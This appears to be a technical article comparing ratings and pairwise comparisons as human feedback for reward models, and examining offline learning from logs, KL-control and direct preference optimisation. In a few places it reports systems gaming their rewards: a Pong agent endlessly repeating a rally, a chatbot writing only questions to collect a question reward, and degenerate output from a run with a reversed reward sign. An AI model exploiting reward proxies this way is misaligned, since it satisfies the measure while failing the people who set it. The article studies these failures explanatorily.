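This study did not test comparisons. The customers' search terms were useful because they bore directly on word choice and customers typed them in order to find something. The star ratings had no such connection. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that customers were rating the photograph, the product or the whole transaction, and they could not rule out malicious ratings. The page also did not explain what three or four stars meant.

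### Ratings against comparisons at Heidelberg

The disappointment at eBay prompted the Heidelberg experiment of 2018, in which Kreutzer and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same translations. They translated German subtitles of TED talks into English with two systems, one trained on general text and the other adapted to the talks. They then picked 400 pairs of translations that were close in length but far apart in an automatic quality score. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Another 14 students chose the better translation in each of the 400 pairs or said they had no preference. All the students were fluent in both languages. The instructions for each task were a few sentences long and did not define "good". A quarter of the items appeared twice to measure each student's consistency.

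The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

It is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. For star ratings, a large gap between two scores lowers it more than a small one.

| Agreement (alpha) | Ratings | Comparisons |
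|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between raters, inconsistent raters removed | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Between raters, disputed items removed | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Same rater, repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Before any cleaning, ratings and comparisons were equally unreliable. Students were more consistent with their own earlier judgements when comparing, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. They also found comparing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 out of ten for ease, against 4.8 for rating. Students who rated translations found it hard to weigh one kind of error against another, or to score a long sentence with a single serious mistake. Those who compared them had trouble with pairs that were equally bad or nearly identical. One pair they disagreed on differed mainly in whether some pension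 plans offered "the people something" or "people anything" between two and 59 funds.

Ratings have one advantage that comparisons lack, because a researcher can correct for the personal scale afterwards. Standardising replaces each score $s$ with

$$z = \frac{s - \text{the rater's mean}}{\text{the rater's standard deviation}}$$

Suppose a harsh rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. The means are 2 and 4, and both standard deviations are 0.82. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of scores into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the apparent disagreement disappears. A raw score of 3 is the harsh rater's highest and the lenient rater's lowest. Standardising matters most when different people rate different outputs. If the harsh rater gives one translation a 3 and the lenient rater gives another a 4, the second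 has the higher raw score but the lower standardised score.

The method needs several ratings from each person, so it cannot correct the score of a shopper who rates only one title. It also assumes that everyone saw outputs of similar quality. If a rater who seems lenient actually saw better translations, standardising would remove a real difference in quality.

The higher agreement after cleaning is weaker evidence for ratings than it looks. The researchers reached 0.51 for ratings by keeping the eight most self-consistent of 16 raters, and 0.39 for comparisons by keeping five of 14 under a different cut-off. When they removed disputed translations instead of people, agreement was slightly higher for comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues still cited 0.51 against 0.39 in a review two years later as showing that comparisons are not easier to judge reliably in translation. The uncleaned figures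 support only the conclusion that neither format had a clear advantage.

### Two ways to train a reward model

The next step was to turn the judgements into reward models. For ratings, Kreutzer and colleagues standardised each student's scores, averaged them for each translation and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. They then used regression, in which the reward model $\hat r_\psi$ learns to predict the resulting number $r$ by minimising the average squared error:

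$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{regression}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r(y_i) - \hat r_\psi(y_i)\big)^2$$

For comparisons they used the Bradley–Terry model, as InstructGPT later did. If $Q_i$ is the share of students who preferred the first translation in pair $i$, and $\hat P_i = \sigma\big(\hat r_\psi(y_i^1) - \hat r_\psi(y_i^2)\big)$ is the share that the reward model predicts, the training minimises

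$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bradley–Terry}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,Q_i \log \hat P_i + (1-Q_i)\log(1-\hat P_i)\,\big]$$

If 70 per cent of students prefer the first of two translations, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the first translation's score is 0.85 higher than the second's, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is about 0.7. Any two scores with that gap give the same loss. Regression on ratings teaches the model how good each translation is, but the Bradley–Terry loss teaches it only that one is better than another, since two terrible translations can produce the same preferences as two excellent ones.

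To test the reward models, the researchers measured the correlation between each model's scores and the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. Fewer edits are better, so a good reward model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.22 for the model trained on ratings and −0.13 for the one trained on comparisons, both weak. The researchers then used each model to train the general translation system with REINFORCE.

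| Training | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 27.0 |
| Logged ratings, no reward model | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on simulated comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated rewards | 32.5 |

Star ratings had been useless at eBay, but here they gave a significant improvement, slightly larger than the one from comparisons. So ratings were not inherently too noisy to learn from. Removing the less consistent raters nearly doubled the measured agreement, but the result stayed at 28.1.

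One reason may be the number of judgements behind each score. Averaging $k$ ratings, each with reliability $\rho$, gives a score with reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

according to a standard formula from psychological testing. If alpha is a fair stand-in for $\rho$, a single rating with a reliability of 0.23 becomes an average with a reliability of 0.83 when 16 people contribute. About two thirds of the eBay titles had only one rating, and nothing suggests that those ratings were even as reliable as a single student's.

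### How far the Heidelberg result goes

The result is much weaker evidence that ratings are better than comparisons. Comparisons also did worse by a similar amount in the simulated rows of the table, which contain no human inconsistency, so the gap probably came from the training rather than from the students' judgements.

Two causes are likely. The comparison model had 400 pairs to learn from, while the rating model had 800 scored translations. The researchers also supplemented both sets with 90,000 automatically scored translations of other text, and drew four fifths of the training batches from this supplement. (The claim that 800 judged translations were enough must be qualified for the same reason.) They converted automatic scores into comparisons by putting the two translations' BLEU scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Because BLEU scores run from 0 to 1, even a perfect translation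 paired with a worthless one counted as only a 73 per cent preference. If the comparison model's supplement used this conversion, the preferences in most of its training data were nearly all close to 50 per cent.

The researchers looked for pairs with large differences in quality, which should have helped comparisons. In real training, however, two samples from one good model are often hard to tell apart.

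The reward models were also small networks that started from word embeddings and lacked the general knowledge of language that OpenAI's reward models got from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Automatic metrics supplied all the final scores, and nobody asked the students or anyone else which trained system translated better. A reward model could have captured human preferences that edit counts and BLEU don't measure.

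A difference of 0.3 BLEU under these conditions does not establish which format is better, but it does show that switching to comparisons was not guaranteed to solve the problem, at least for short texts judged by bilingual students.

### Agreement among OpenAI's labellers

OpenAI used comparisons for all its text reward models from 2019 to 2022, so a change of format cannot explain differences between those projects. Their raw agreement figures are not directly comparable, because the rate of chance agreement varies. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time, while the later projects' figures are for pairs, where they would agree 50 per cent of the time. The last column adjusts for this by subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and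 1 means perfect agreement.

| Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with one another, 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) | 60% | 0.47 |
| Researchers with labellers on sentiment, 2019 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Researchers with labellers on summaries, 2019 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Researchers with one another on summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | 0.46 |
| Researchers with labellers on summaries, 2020 | 77% | 0.54 |
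| Labellers with one another, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% | 0.45 |

The researchers agreed among themselves about equally well in both years, but labellers' agreement with them on summaries rose from 0.28 to about 0.5. (Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73 per cent, or 0.46, for their whole training set.) Both projects summarised Reddit posts.

In 2019 the labellers, hired through Scale AI, had written instructions and about 100 examples. Their choices were far from random, since a majority of three labellers preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97 per cent of the time. They agreed on something the researchers didn't want, and a system trained on their choices learnt to copy sentences from the posts. Comparing outputs removes differences in how raters use a rating scale, but it doesn't correct a shared misunderstanding of the task.

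Stiennon and colleagues worked to make the labelling reliable. They first made many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements, then wrote instructions that listed the qualities of a good summary in order of importance. New labellers went through paid training, where they were shown which summary the researchers had chosen for some pairs and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed. Labellers could then ask questions in a chat room, attend office hours and see examples of their disagreements. They also wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the shared chat room and detailed instructions, and added a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content.

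The researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80 per cent on the easiest. On pairs they had discussed, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time, though people who have just discussed a case may agree because one has persuaded the other.

These are comparisons between projects rather than a controlled experiment. Stiennon and colleagues changed the labellers, the number of options and the training at the same time, and their models wrote different summaries. Brief instructions had been enough in 2017, when contractors received one or two sentences about each game or robot and typically chose between clips in three to five seconds. Anyone can see whether a simulated robot is moving forwards, but judging whether a summary has left out something important takes longer and requires knowing what counts as important.

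The contrast between ratings and comparisons was also less sharp at OpenAI than the view implies. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers compared summaries by marking on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Labellers used the scale differently, so the researchers set a separate high-confidence threshold for each. Labellers also rated single summaries from 1 to 7, with descriptions provided for scores of 1, 4 and 7. The model trained on feedback received the top overall score 45 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the supervised model and 23 per cent for the human-written summaries. Instructed labellers therefore put the feedback model first when using absolute ratings, as they did when comparing.

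Random noise was a smaller problem than this view suggests. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labellers who agreed least with others, the reward model did not improve. Leaving out low-confidence judgements made it slightly worse. A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but the team usually collected only one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs. With tens of thousands of judgements, a reward model can average out many random errors, but not an error that most labellers share.

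### Later tests with large models

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia ran the experiment that was missing in 2018. They collected ratings and comparisons for the same prompts and answers, and used them to train reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Annotators rated each of two answers from 1 to 5, then recorded which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the right answer in a pair higher.

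| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted method multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the annotators preferred the winner. Comparisons performed practically as well as ratings with this weighting and slightly worse without it, even though a benchmark made of pairs might seem to favour them. Combining the two formats worked best, presumably because each recorded something the other missed. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases.

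This is the cleanest evidence on format, but it doesn't test what happened at eBay. The annotators saw both answers on screen when they rated them, so each rating involved a comparison. They had also studied detailed guidelines, and the results were heavily cleaned. Initial agreement on the preferences was 0.49 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pairs without a clear winner, which raises agreement almost by definition.

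Wang and colleagues also report results that show the effect of a dataset's quality separately from its format. Earlier reward models built on one 70-billion-parameter model and trained on any of three older datasets scored at most 60 per cent on the benchmark's hard conversation questions, where guessing gives 50. Those datasets included Anthropic's collection of comparisons and Nvidia's first collection of ratings. The same model scored above 80 per cent after training on Nvidia's second collection of ratings. Replacing poor ratings with good ones made far more difference than replacing ratings with comparisons did in the matched test.

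Researchers have since trained models on even simpler judgements. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a 2024 method, needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its developers reported that it matched or outperformed methods trained on comparisons, for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In many of their tests, however, the labels came from splitting existing comparisons into winners and losers, so someone had already compared the outputs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also points out that a reward model trained as a classifier doesn't need pairs.

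That paper also models noise by making the chance of a correct comparison depend on both the annotator's ability and the gap in quality between the two outputs. If the chance follows the Bradley–Terry curve, it is $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\beta$ is ability and $\Delta$ is the gap, so doubling an annotator's ability helps as much as doubling the gap. Either training labellers carefully or choosing pairs carefully can therefore reduce noise, and neither is built into the comparison format.

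Translation researchers moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. The annual evaluation at WMT, the main machine translation conference, relied on judges' rankings of competing translations until 2016. From 2017, the year Christiano and colleagues made the case for comparisons, its official results came from ratings of single translations on a 100-point scale, standardised for each judge. Evaluating a whole system is easier than training on individual outputs, because thousands of ratings go into one average. Still, the field switched to ratings after long experience with rankings.

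### Would comparisons have rescued the eBay experiment?

Comparisons might have helped somewhat. A customer annoyed by a late delivery may give one star to a perfect translation. If that customer instead chose between two translations of the same title, the annoyance, the product and its photograph would affect both equally. A comparison cancels out these influences, along with the customer's leniency. This is a better argument for comparisons than any difference found among the Heidelberg students. But using comparisons could not have given customers a reason to answer carefully or settled whether they should value completeness above fluency, and the three experts who had been told which to value still disagreed.

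Overall, the evidence suggests that the quality of the judging mattered more than whether people gave ratings or comparisons. Ratings from fluent students improved a translation system, whereas ratings from shoppers had not. Comparisons from poorly aligned labellers produced a summariser that copied from its source text, while those from well-trained labellers produced a good one. Other things also changed in each case, and nobody has yet compared trained and untrained raters in both formats on the same outputs.

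Comparisons may have mattered more because of how developers had to collect them than because they were less noisy. A live product's logs contain ratings and clicks but no choices between alternatives. To get comparisons, a developer has to generate several outputs for the same input and usually has to pay labellers to read them all. The developer can then train the labellers and choose which outputs they see.

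## The view that logs were the wrong thing to learn from

On this view, the main obstacle in translation and dialogue was that a log holds reactions only to outputs a product has already shown. Training changes what a system writes, and an old log contains no evidence about the new outputs. Labellers can compare outputs that no customer has seen, so OpenAI's labellers could read new samples from a model during training and mark down mistakes that the training had introduced.

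Christiano and colleagues had seen the danger in 2017, when training a reward model only on clips from the start of a run sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. A program playing Pong, for instance, learnt to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. A KL penalty, which their method lacked, might have prevented some of this.

### Why a product's log contains no experiments

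Companies have good reason to show only their system's most likely output. Someone who uses a translation service wants one translation and won't read and grade several, and the company wants to show its best. The log will therefore contain only one translation of a sentence, even if users submit it a thousand times.

Instead of learning from logs, a company could update its system after every user reaction and let it try different outputs. Kreutzer and colleagues, in their 2020 review, call this too risky because some feedback is malicious or unrepresentative and a developer can easily misread the rest. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, add that constant updating would slow the service down and that companies want to test a new version before they release it. The company is left with a log of triples $(x_t, y_t, \delta_t)$, each made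 up of an input, the output the system showed, and a reward between 0 and 1.

### Correcting for the old system's choices

The standard way to learn from such a list comes from statistics. Suppose the old system sometimes tried alternatives, and the log records the probability $\mu(y_t \mid x_t)$ with which it chose each output. This probability is called the propensity. Inverse propensity scoring estimates the average reward that a new policy $\pi$ would have earned on the same inputs:

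$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t\, \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Suppose the old system showed translation A 90% of the time and translation B 10% of the time, and the new policy would show each half the time. The estimate multiplies each reward for A by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each reward for B by 0.5/0.1, or 5. In ten typical log entries, the nine As together then have the same weight as the one B, which matches how often the new policy would show each.

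If the old system always showed A, there is no B in the log to give more weight to. Theorists had proved in 2008 that learning from a log is impossible in general unless the old system explored enough. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tried it for translation anyway. They set every propensity to 1, which gives an objective they call deterministic propensity matching:

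$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \delta_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)$$

The objective has a serious flaw: it rewards the system for making bad logged translations more likely. If a log contains translations of two different sentences, a good one with reward 0.9 and a bad one with reward 0.1, and the new policy gives them probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the objective is $(0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2)/2$. Both terms are positive, so raising either probability increases the objective, and the maximum is at $p_1 = p_2 = 1$. The system therefore learns to produce the bad translation every time, though it learns this more slowly than it learns to produce the good one. Recording real propensities would not help, since dividing by them leaves both terms positive.

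One remedy is self-normalisation, which divides by the total probability that the policy gives to the logged outputs:

$$\hat V_{\text{norm}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_t \delta_t\, \pi(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t \mid x_t)} = \frac{0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2}{p_1 + p_2}$$

| Probability of the good translation | Probability of the bad translation | Plain objective | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
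| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.455 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.90 |

The bad translation now reduces the good one's weight, so training lowers the bad one's probability. But the last row shows another flaw, which Lawrence and colleagues proved in general. The self-normalised objective is at its maximum even when the good translation has a probability of only 0.01, as long as the bad one has a probability of zero. In a longer log, a translation with a reward of 0.85 would also lose all its probability if another had a reward of 0.9. The objective doesn't control which outputs gain the probability that the logged ones lose, and those outputs may be worse than anything in the log.

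To deal with this, the Heidelberg researchers trained a reward model on the log and used it to score outputs that the old system had never shown. Their combined objective, leaving out a scaling factor, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(\delta_t - \hat\delta(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\bar\pi(y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y}\hat\delta(x_t,y)\,\pi(y \mid x_t)\Big]$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the reward model's prediction and $\bar\pi$ is the self-normalised probability. The second sum favours any output with a high predicted reward, whether or not it is in the log. The first term corrects the predictions wherever the log contains a real reward. In 2017, then, translation researchers were already using a learned reward model to get beyond the outputs in a log.

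### How well the corrections worked

Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives on a statistical translation system, the type that neural networks were then replacing. They trained the system on general text, had it translate sentences from a new domain, and logged a BLEU score for each translation as simulated feedback. The figures below are BLEU scores on test sentences.

| Training | TED talks, German to English | News, French to English |
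|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalised objective | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| With reward model | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| With reward model, scaled | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| System tuned on reference translations | 25.58 | 28.08 |

For the talks, learning from a deterministic log closed about 70 per cent of the gap to a system that had the references. The researchers also made a log in which the system sampled its translations at random, as the theory requires. With that log, the best method scored 24.85, not significantly better than the 24.78 reached with the deterministic log.

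They attribute this to accidental exploration in the log. The system tries only one translation of each sentence, but it translates the same word differently in different sentences. If the German word "Bank" becomes "bank" in a sentence about money and "bench" in one about a park, the rewards for the two translations give some information about when each choice is right.

This is direct evidence against the claim that nobody can learn from a log without exploration, but the test was easy. The rewards came from reference translations, so they had none of the noise of human feedback. The system also had only 12 to 14 adjustable weights, and each of up to 122,000 logged translations provided information about those same few weights, whereas a neural network has millions. Self-normalisation was also awkward for neural networks, because it requires the current probability of every output in the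 log. A later version instead reused probabilities from an earlier point in training. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, this version learnt successfully from real human feedback in semantic parsing, where a system turns questions into database queries.

The eBay experiments suggest the same conclusion, because a neural system learnt from simulated ratings in a deterministic log but not from customers' real ratings.

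### The price of exploring on customers

If logs lack exploration, a company could let its live system explore. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition at the 2017 WMT conference that tried this with simulated users. Amazon and Heidelberg University ran it together. Teams began with systems trained on general text, such as news and parliamentary proceedings. An Amazon server then sent them 1,297,974 German product descriptions, one at a time. Each system had one attempt at translating a description into English, received the translation's BLEU score as a reward, and could adjust itself before the next description.

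The organisers added up each system's rewards over the whole sequence, so a system paid for every bad translation it tried. Dividing their totals by the number of sentences gives these averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| System | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Copying the German text unchanged | 0.05 |
| Heidelberg neural system, no learning | 0.17 |
| The same system, learning from feedback | 0.18 |
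| University of Maryland system, no learning | 0.19 |
| Neural system trained on the hidden references | 0.60 |

The winning team, from Maryland, did not use the feedback. It trained its system on the sentences in the general training data that most resembled product descriptions. Three statistical systems that did learn from feedback all received lower rewards than a similar system that was not updated. Learning from over a million rewards therefore helped less than choosing suitable training text, and hardly at all compared with using the references.

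The same team also tried learning from feedback (Sharaf, Feng and colleagues, 2017, *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task*). Their policy gradient method had to sample its translations instead of always choosing the most probable words, which immediately lowered its BLEU score by about 3 points, from about 20. On the development data, the system needed about 40,000 judged sentences to recover.

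A large online shop translates that many titles quickly, so the loss alone would not rule out live exploration. But the figure is probably too low, because the team had already trained a helper network, which predicts rewards to steady training, on 320,000 earlier translations and their scores, and because human feedback is much noisier than BLEU. A bug also sent some sentences to the final test in the wrong order, so nobody knows how the method would have done there. The organisers wanted any future competition to include learning from logs.

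Using paid labellers avoids most of this problem, because they expect to see bad outputs and no sale depends on what they read. A laboratory can therefore let its model explore as much as its labelling budget allows.

### Chatbots that learnt from a fixed batch

In 2020, Jaques and colleagues published the most thorough attempt to train a chatbot on logged conversations. They put more than 40 chatbots online, all trained on film dialogue or Reddit conversations, and collected 46,061 exchanges with users. Removing one-character messages, profanity and invalid inputs left 45,179. They chose to train offline because Microsoft's Tay had shown what people might teach a bot that learns live. Because so many chatbots wrote the replies, the log was much more varied than a company's would be.

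They used Q-learning, which differs from the policy gradient methods described so far. A network estimates the total reward $Q(s,a)$ that the chatbot can still expect if it adds token $a$ to the conversation $s$. The training target for each estimate is the reward received now plus the best estimate for the next step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)$$

Here $\gamma$, set to 0.5, makes later rewards count for less. In principle the method can learn from anybody's conversations. The maximum causes trouble because most of the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary never followed a given conversation in the log, so their estimates are guesses. If all 20,000 tokens are in fact worthless, but the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest estimate will be about 0.4, and the method will treat that token as valuable. A chatbot that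 learns live would try the token, get a poor reaction and correct the estimate, but one that learns from a log can't make that correction. The plain Q-learning chatbot came to write things like "where did you say to me?", and it exploited a reward for asking questions by writing only questions.

The remedy was a KL penalty, which Natasha Jaques had helped to develop for another purpose. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, wanted a melody generator to follow rules of music theory without forgetting what real tunes sound like. They also tried the method on strings that describe molecules. In both cases the reward captured only part of what makes a good result, so they used the pretrained model to supply the rest. This approach is called KL-control. It maximises

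$$L(q) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(\tau)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a whole sequence, $q$ is the policy's distribution over sequences, $p$ is the pretrained model's, and $c$ sets the balance. Multiplying by $c$ does not change which policy is best, and it produces the objective of the assistant recipe, with $c$ in place of $\beta$.

To use this for learning token by token, one needs only the definition of the divergence, which is the average of $\log q(\tau) - \log p(\tau)$ over the policy's own sequences. Both probabilities are products over tokens, so their logarithms are sums. The objective therefore splits into a modified reward for each token:

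$$\frac{r(s_t,a_t)}{c} + \log p(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The middle term penalizes tokens that are unlikely under the pretrained model. A token with probability 0.5 loses 0.7, while one with probability 0.0001 loses 9.2, so overestimating an unlikely token's value is rarely enough to make the model choose it. The last term rewards variety. One version of the method, Ψ-learning, also replaces the maximum with a smoother function, $\log\sum_a e^{\Psi(s,a)}$, where $\Psi$ takes the place of $Q$. To further guard against overestimates, the researchers computed each estimate of future reward five times, with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the lowest.

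The chatbots had 76.6 million parameters, and this stage of training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card. The reward was a weighted sum of eight measures, including laughter and positive sentiment in the user's reply, questions from the bot, and a lack of repetition. The researchers picked these measures because replies with more upvotes scored higher on them.

For the test, 80 people recruited on Mechanical Turk talked to the chatbots and gave 600 ratings in all. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7 each, so the combined score can range from 5 to 35. The last column shows how positively people reacted during the chats, on a standardised scale where 0 is average.

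| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no learning from feedback | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with lowest-of-five estimates | 9.38 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, a rival offline method | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.20 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

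KL-control clearly outperformed the other ways of learning from the log, but every chatbot that learnt from the log was worse than the one that had not. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger baseline, the baseline again did better, scoring 18.59 against 14.67 for the best KL-control version. The KL-control chatbots did get more of the responses they were trained to elicit, as people laughed more and wrote more cheerfully. But people didn't think the conversations were better, mainly because the bots repeated themselves.

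So the reward was at least part of the problem. In a further test, the researchers kept the log and the Ψ-learning method and changed only the reward. Training only for a positive tone in the bot's own messages gave a total of 12.05, and training only against repetition gave 15.48, close to the baseline. This 3.4-point difference is as large as the one between KL-control and plain Q-learning.

Users could also give explicit feedback by voting replies up or down, but Jaques and colleagues concluded that the votes were too sparse to learn from. The website encouraged people to vote, but they did so too rarely because voting interrupts a conversation. A chatbot trained on the votes received no more upvotes than the others. Its total rating of 14.53 was still among the higher ones, but the margins of error were about two points, so the experiment can't really show whether votes work better or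 worse as a reward than laughter or sentiment.

These chatbots didn't collect fresh reactions as they learnt, so the experiment can't show how much the log itself was responsible for the results. A side test with a simple pole-balancing game suggests that it matters which situations a log covers. When the log came only from an expert player, plain Q-learning failed because the log had no examples of what follows a mistake. KL-control did well even with this log.

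### Fresh judgements at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues took their KL penalty from *Sequence Tutor* and from the 2019 version of the chatbot work by Jaques and colleagues, and combined it with people who were paid to judge new samples. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, ten times as many as the chatbots. For each prompt the model wrote four outputs and a labeller picked the best. If the labeller chose output $b$, the reward model's training loss was

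$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four. There were four tasks: continuing a story in a happy way, continuing it with vivid physical description, and summarising either Reddit posts or news articles.

In the online version, labellers judged samples from the current policy throughout the run, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, labellers judged only samples from the original GPT-2. Even the online version relied heavily on its reward model, because the policy generated two million outputs during a run and labellers made at most 60,000 choices.

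The team then asked the same pool of labellers that had supplied the training judgements to choose between the results.

| Task | Preferred online version | Preferred offline version |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations (5,000 labels) | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations (5,000 labels) | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries (60,000 labels) | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries (60,000 labels) | 65% | 35% |

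(The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for Reddit summaries, but its table of results gives 64.) Fresh judgements made no difference on the simple style tasks. People preferred the offline-trained model's continuations to those of plain GPT-2 at least 86 per cent of the time.

The online model's advantage in summarisation is less secure than it looks. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the team lacked the resources to repeat them. On Reddit posts, the online model trained on 60,000 labels lost to the one trained on 30,000, with labellers preferring it only 40 per cent of the time. If chance can produce a result like that, it could also account for much of the online model's lead. The labellers also rewarded copying, so a model that had learned their habits more closely would score better with them.

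Collecting fresh judgements also caused problems. Sampling, labelling and training had to run at the same time, so a bug in any of them stopped all three. By the time the labelling company, Scale AI, identified a careless worker, some of that person's choices had already gone into the reward model. In an earlier version that used ratings from 1 to 10, labellers adjusted to the outputs they were seeing, so the meaning of a score changed as the model did. In one run, which continued while the researchers slept, a coding mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers kept giving sexually explicit text the lowest scores, so the model learnt to write nothing else.

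The team blamed the disappointing summaries on poor labels, and thought that rushing to collect them online had lowered their quality. They had collected the offline labels in the same rush, so the offline version didn't benefit from slower, more careful labelling either. They planned to collect future judgements in batches, and noted that Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with their question-answering bot in 2016. Stiennon and colleagues then used batches. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models rather than from the policy in training, so it was closer to the offline version than to the online one.

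Training on fresh outputs did not remove the need for the KL penalty either. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to score well on an automatic measure of positive sentiment, and it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The Q-learning chatbots, which had learnt from a log, had written similar nonsense without the penalty.

### Direct preference optimisation

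The strongest objection to blaming logs is a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never samples an output during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the exact solution to the assistant recipe's objective. Written out in full, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

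$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

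Here $y_w$ is the output that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If training has doubled the probability of $y_w$ and halved that of $y_l$, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy implies a 53 per cent chance that a labeller would prefer $y_w$. Training continues to widen the gap, with larger steps for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. The method uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

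This loss avoids the flaw in the two-entry log. It doesn't change when both outputs become more probable by the same factor, so a bad output can't gain probability merely because it was logged. But it shares a weakness with self-normalisation. The loss also falls if both outputs become less probable and the worse one's probability drops faster, and it doesn't determine which other outputs become more probable.

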